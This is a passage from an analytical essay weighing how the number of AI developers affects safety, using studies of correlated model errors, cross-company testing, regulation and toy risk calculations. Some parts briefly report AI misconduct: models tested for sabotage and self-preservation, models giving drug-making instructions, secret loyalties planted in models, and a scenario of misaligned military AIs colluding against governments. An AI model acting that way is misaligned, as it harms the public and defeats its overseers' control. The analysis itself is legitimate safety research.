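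They give more weight to the objection that a monoculture explores too little. They simulated people who repeatedly choose between two options, always picking the one that has done better so far. If everyone sees the same results, a few unlucky early ones can make everyone abandon the better option for good. Separate groups that didn't share results identified the better option more often. Similarly, a safety research method that fails in its first trials might disappear if only two developers try it, but if ten do, one might persist and make it work.

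### How often rival models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. These percentages are not values of *ρ*, because they cover only questions both models got wrong and don't show how often that happened.

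*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree most of the time anyway. It found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, but didn't establish why.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured *ρ* directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate of 8% and a *ρ* of 0.56, two judges both err 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors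 were independent. On safety questions, the correlation was 0.60.

Measured correlations differ from task to task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks, eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini were barely correlated with each other (0.12) or with those eight. A *ρ* of 0.6 is therefore realistic for some pairs of leading models and some tasks, but far too high for others.

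Even an accurate *ρ* isn't enough to predict how often a whole group of models fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. All the models seem to fail some problems for a shared reason that pairwise correlations don't capture. But 17 is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by all 67.

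Multiple-choice tests may hide failures that all models share. When models had to write their own answers to 79 science questions, there were ten that every model got wrong, but there were none when the models could choose from a list of answers. Most real uses of AI don't come with such a list.

### Would more developers bring more diversity?

If errors are strongly correlated, adding developers brings little diversity. Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information as *n* correlated ones:

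*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Number of developers | Independent equivalent if *ρ* = 0.2 | If *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from twelve developers to three loses very little diversity, because there was little to begin with. The loss is much larger at 0.2.

Having separate companies seems to do little to lower the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. Chen found a somewhat larger difference, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between companies and 0.40 to 0.53 within them. On the smaller of Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while a typical increase in one model's accuracy raised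 it by 5.5 points.

This may be because developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, which employees take with them when they change jobs. A newcomer may also save money by training its model on an existing model's answers, and could copy that model's mistakes along with its abilities.

Models that differ in ability are a more diverse group than models of similar ability. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The small models were much less accurate, but their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models. On the safety questions, adding them raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 67% to 71%. The small models came from Meta, Alibaba, Google, Mistral AI and Microsoft, so this result isn't an argument for having more companies. A large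 developer can supply this kind of diversity by keeping its weaker models available.

Wrong answers to exam questions may also be a poor guide to safety flaws. FAR.AI's red-teaming showed that some leading models are far easier to jailbreak than others. Safeguards depend on how much a company spends on them and what it chooses to block, so they can differ greatly even if the underlying models have the same knowledge and make the same errors. Having more developers therefore probably adds more variety in safeguards than in knowledge.

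Diversity is also useful only if there is an independent way to check which model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Rivals as testers

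Competitors are well placed to do some of that checking. They have the experts and computing power that outside evaluators lack, and they gain customers if a rival's product turns out to be unsafe. Each model has four potential testers of this kind if there are five developers, one if there are two, and none if there is only one.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in simulated situations, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). They looked for sabotage, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Neither company found serious misalignment, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic judged o3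 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

It is encouraging that Anthropic published a result so favourable to a competitor, because rivals might exaggerate each other's flaws. But the tests covered models already on sale, so they could not have prevented a bad release, and both companies had agreed to take part. If there were only two developers, each would also know that a harsh report could provoke one in return. An understanding to go easy on each other is harder to keep among five developers, for the same reason that a safety agreement is.

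Rival developers don't need permission to test a public model. The researchers who found the flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards worked for Amazon, which also develops AI models.

Using a rival's model as an automatic tester is less reliable than using a rival's staff. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, a Llama model scored 51% and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 41%, but a larger Qwen model judged the small Qwen's written answers to be right 71% of the time and Llama's 67%. A developer that uses a competitor's model as a grader instead of its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

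### Employees and regulators

An employee can more easily refuse to go along with a company's safety decisions if another company will offer them a similar job. Amodei's account of asking new recruits about safety practices, described earlier, suggests that at least one developer sees this mobility as a way to influence its competitors. With a single developer, the same employee would have to stay or leave the field. But resignations also weaken safety at the company, because it loses the people most likely to object next time.

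A regulator can also stop a developer more easily when there are several. If five companies serve equal shares of the market, stopping one removes 20% of supply, and the other four have to expand by 25% to replace it. With three companies, the other two have to expand by 50%. With only one, there is no other supplier, and a government would find it very hard to shut down the only system its hospitals, banks and armed forces used, even if it knew the system was unsafe.

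While Fable 5 was suspended, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. Had Anthropic been the only developer, the American government might have hesitated to restrict the model. But alternatives don't always improve safety. A customer who switches from a suspended model to one with weaker safeguards may increase the danger. And if every developer's model has the same flaw, restricting one company achieves little, so the regulator has to choose between restricting all of them and restricting none.

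Outside evaluators lose independence as well when there are fewer developers, since each client or source of access then matters more to them.

### A single Western project

The extreme case is a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The research organisation Forethought examines what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts in its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It expects less racing between Western companies, but perhaps not much less, since regulation could also slow a race and competition sometimes rewards safety. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because a merged project might gain a larger lead and more time for safety, or it might prompt China to merge its own efforts and speed up.

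Forethought's main worry is concentrated power, for several reasons:

- Fewer people outside the project would have the technical knowledge to expose wrongdoing.
- The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- It would work more closely with the government, and each would be less able to restrain the other.
- Someone could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group.

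At worst, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. A government could try to prevent this by limiting the project's authority and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought considers such limits weaker than competition, because the people in charge could later remove them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business.

It tentatively concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", though it is more confident that the answer is very unclear. This conclusion depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could accept the same arguments about power and still prefer one project, if they thought it would be more careful. Forethought also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than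 how many projects there are. In January 2026 it published *The International AGI Project Series*, which considers a joint project between governments, but it doesn't plan to continue most of that work.

Having several developers should protect people better from deliberate sabotage than from accidental flaws. Companies that train on similar data may all produce models with the same blind spot, but a conspirator who plants a secret loyalty in one company's model hasn't planted it in the others. This supports a recommendation in *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Buying from several providers would help much less if their models all shared an accidental flaw. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes a case in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed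 forces are both misaligned and cooperate against both governments, despite having different goals.

Several developers can restrain one another only while they are close in ability, though such close rivalry also makes a dangerous race more likely. Cotra wrote in June that the top companies were within a few months of each other, but warned that one could pull far ahead if AI began to speed up its own development. Ten developers would then offer little more protection from the leader than a market with only one.

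People who fear concentrated power don't agree on who would abuse it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI away from a few very rich owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control or ownership. A government could own several developers and keep them separate, so nationalisation would not necessarily reduce their number. But they would all answer to the same owner, and the public might never see one developer's report on another's failures.

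### More chances to find a flaw, more chances of disaster

Having more developers raises both the chance that someone exposes a shared flaw and the chance that someone causes a disaster. Suppose all models have a common flaw, and each developer has a 20% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 89% with ten developers (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 49% with three. If each developer also has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18% with ten developers and 6% with three.

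To compare the two effects, suppose the common flaw might exist and would cause a disaster unless somebody exposed it. The next table gives the total chance of disaster from either cause.

| Number of developers | If the common flaw is 10% likely | 30% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| 10 | 19% | 21% | 23% |

The safest number of developers is one in the first case, six in the second and eight in the third. These aren't recommendations, because all the inputs are invented. But the table shows that two people who agree about how careful each developer is can still disagree about how many developers there should be if they disagree about how likely a shared flaw is.

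The calculation assumes that developers succeed and fail independently, so it probably overstates both effects. Chen uses a "common shock" formula for failures that are partly shared. If all *m* models fail together with probability *π*, and otherwise each fails independently with probability *a*, the chance that they all fail is *π* + (1 − *π*)*a*^*m*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no developer's methods can detect the flaw, and otherwise each developer has a 40% chance of finding it. Each developer's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 50% with ten developers and 39% with three. The advantage of ten developers over three falls from 40 percentage points to 11, even though the correlation between any two developers is only 0.25.

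Disasters can have a common cause too. If half of each developer's 2% risk comes from something that would affect all of them at once, the chance of disaster is 11% with ten developers and 4% with three, instead of 18% and 6%.

The 20% and 2% may also depend on the number of developers. Ten companies with thin profits might each test less than three rich ones would, and closer competition might make each more reckless. But if three companies took over the others' chips and staff and ran just as many risky projects, the risk would stay near 18%. A disaster at one of three large companies could also be larger than one at a smaller company, because more people would depend on its model.

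Finding a flaw doesn't help other developers unless they hear about it. A developer may keep a flaw secret to avoid embarrassment or to protect its research. If developers report only half of what they find, the chance that at least one reports the flaw is 65% with ten developers and 27% with three.

Good outside evaluators can make up for much of the loss when there are fewer developers. If they have a 60% chance of exposing the flaw, independently of the companies, the total chance is 96% with ten developers and 80% with three. The difference is 16 points, compared with 40 without outside evaluators. But evaluators who rely on the same tests and the same AI graders as the companies would miss many of the same flaws.
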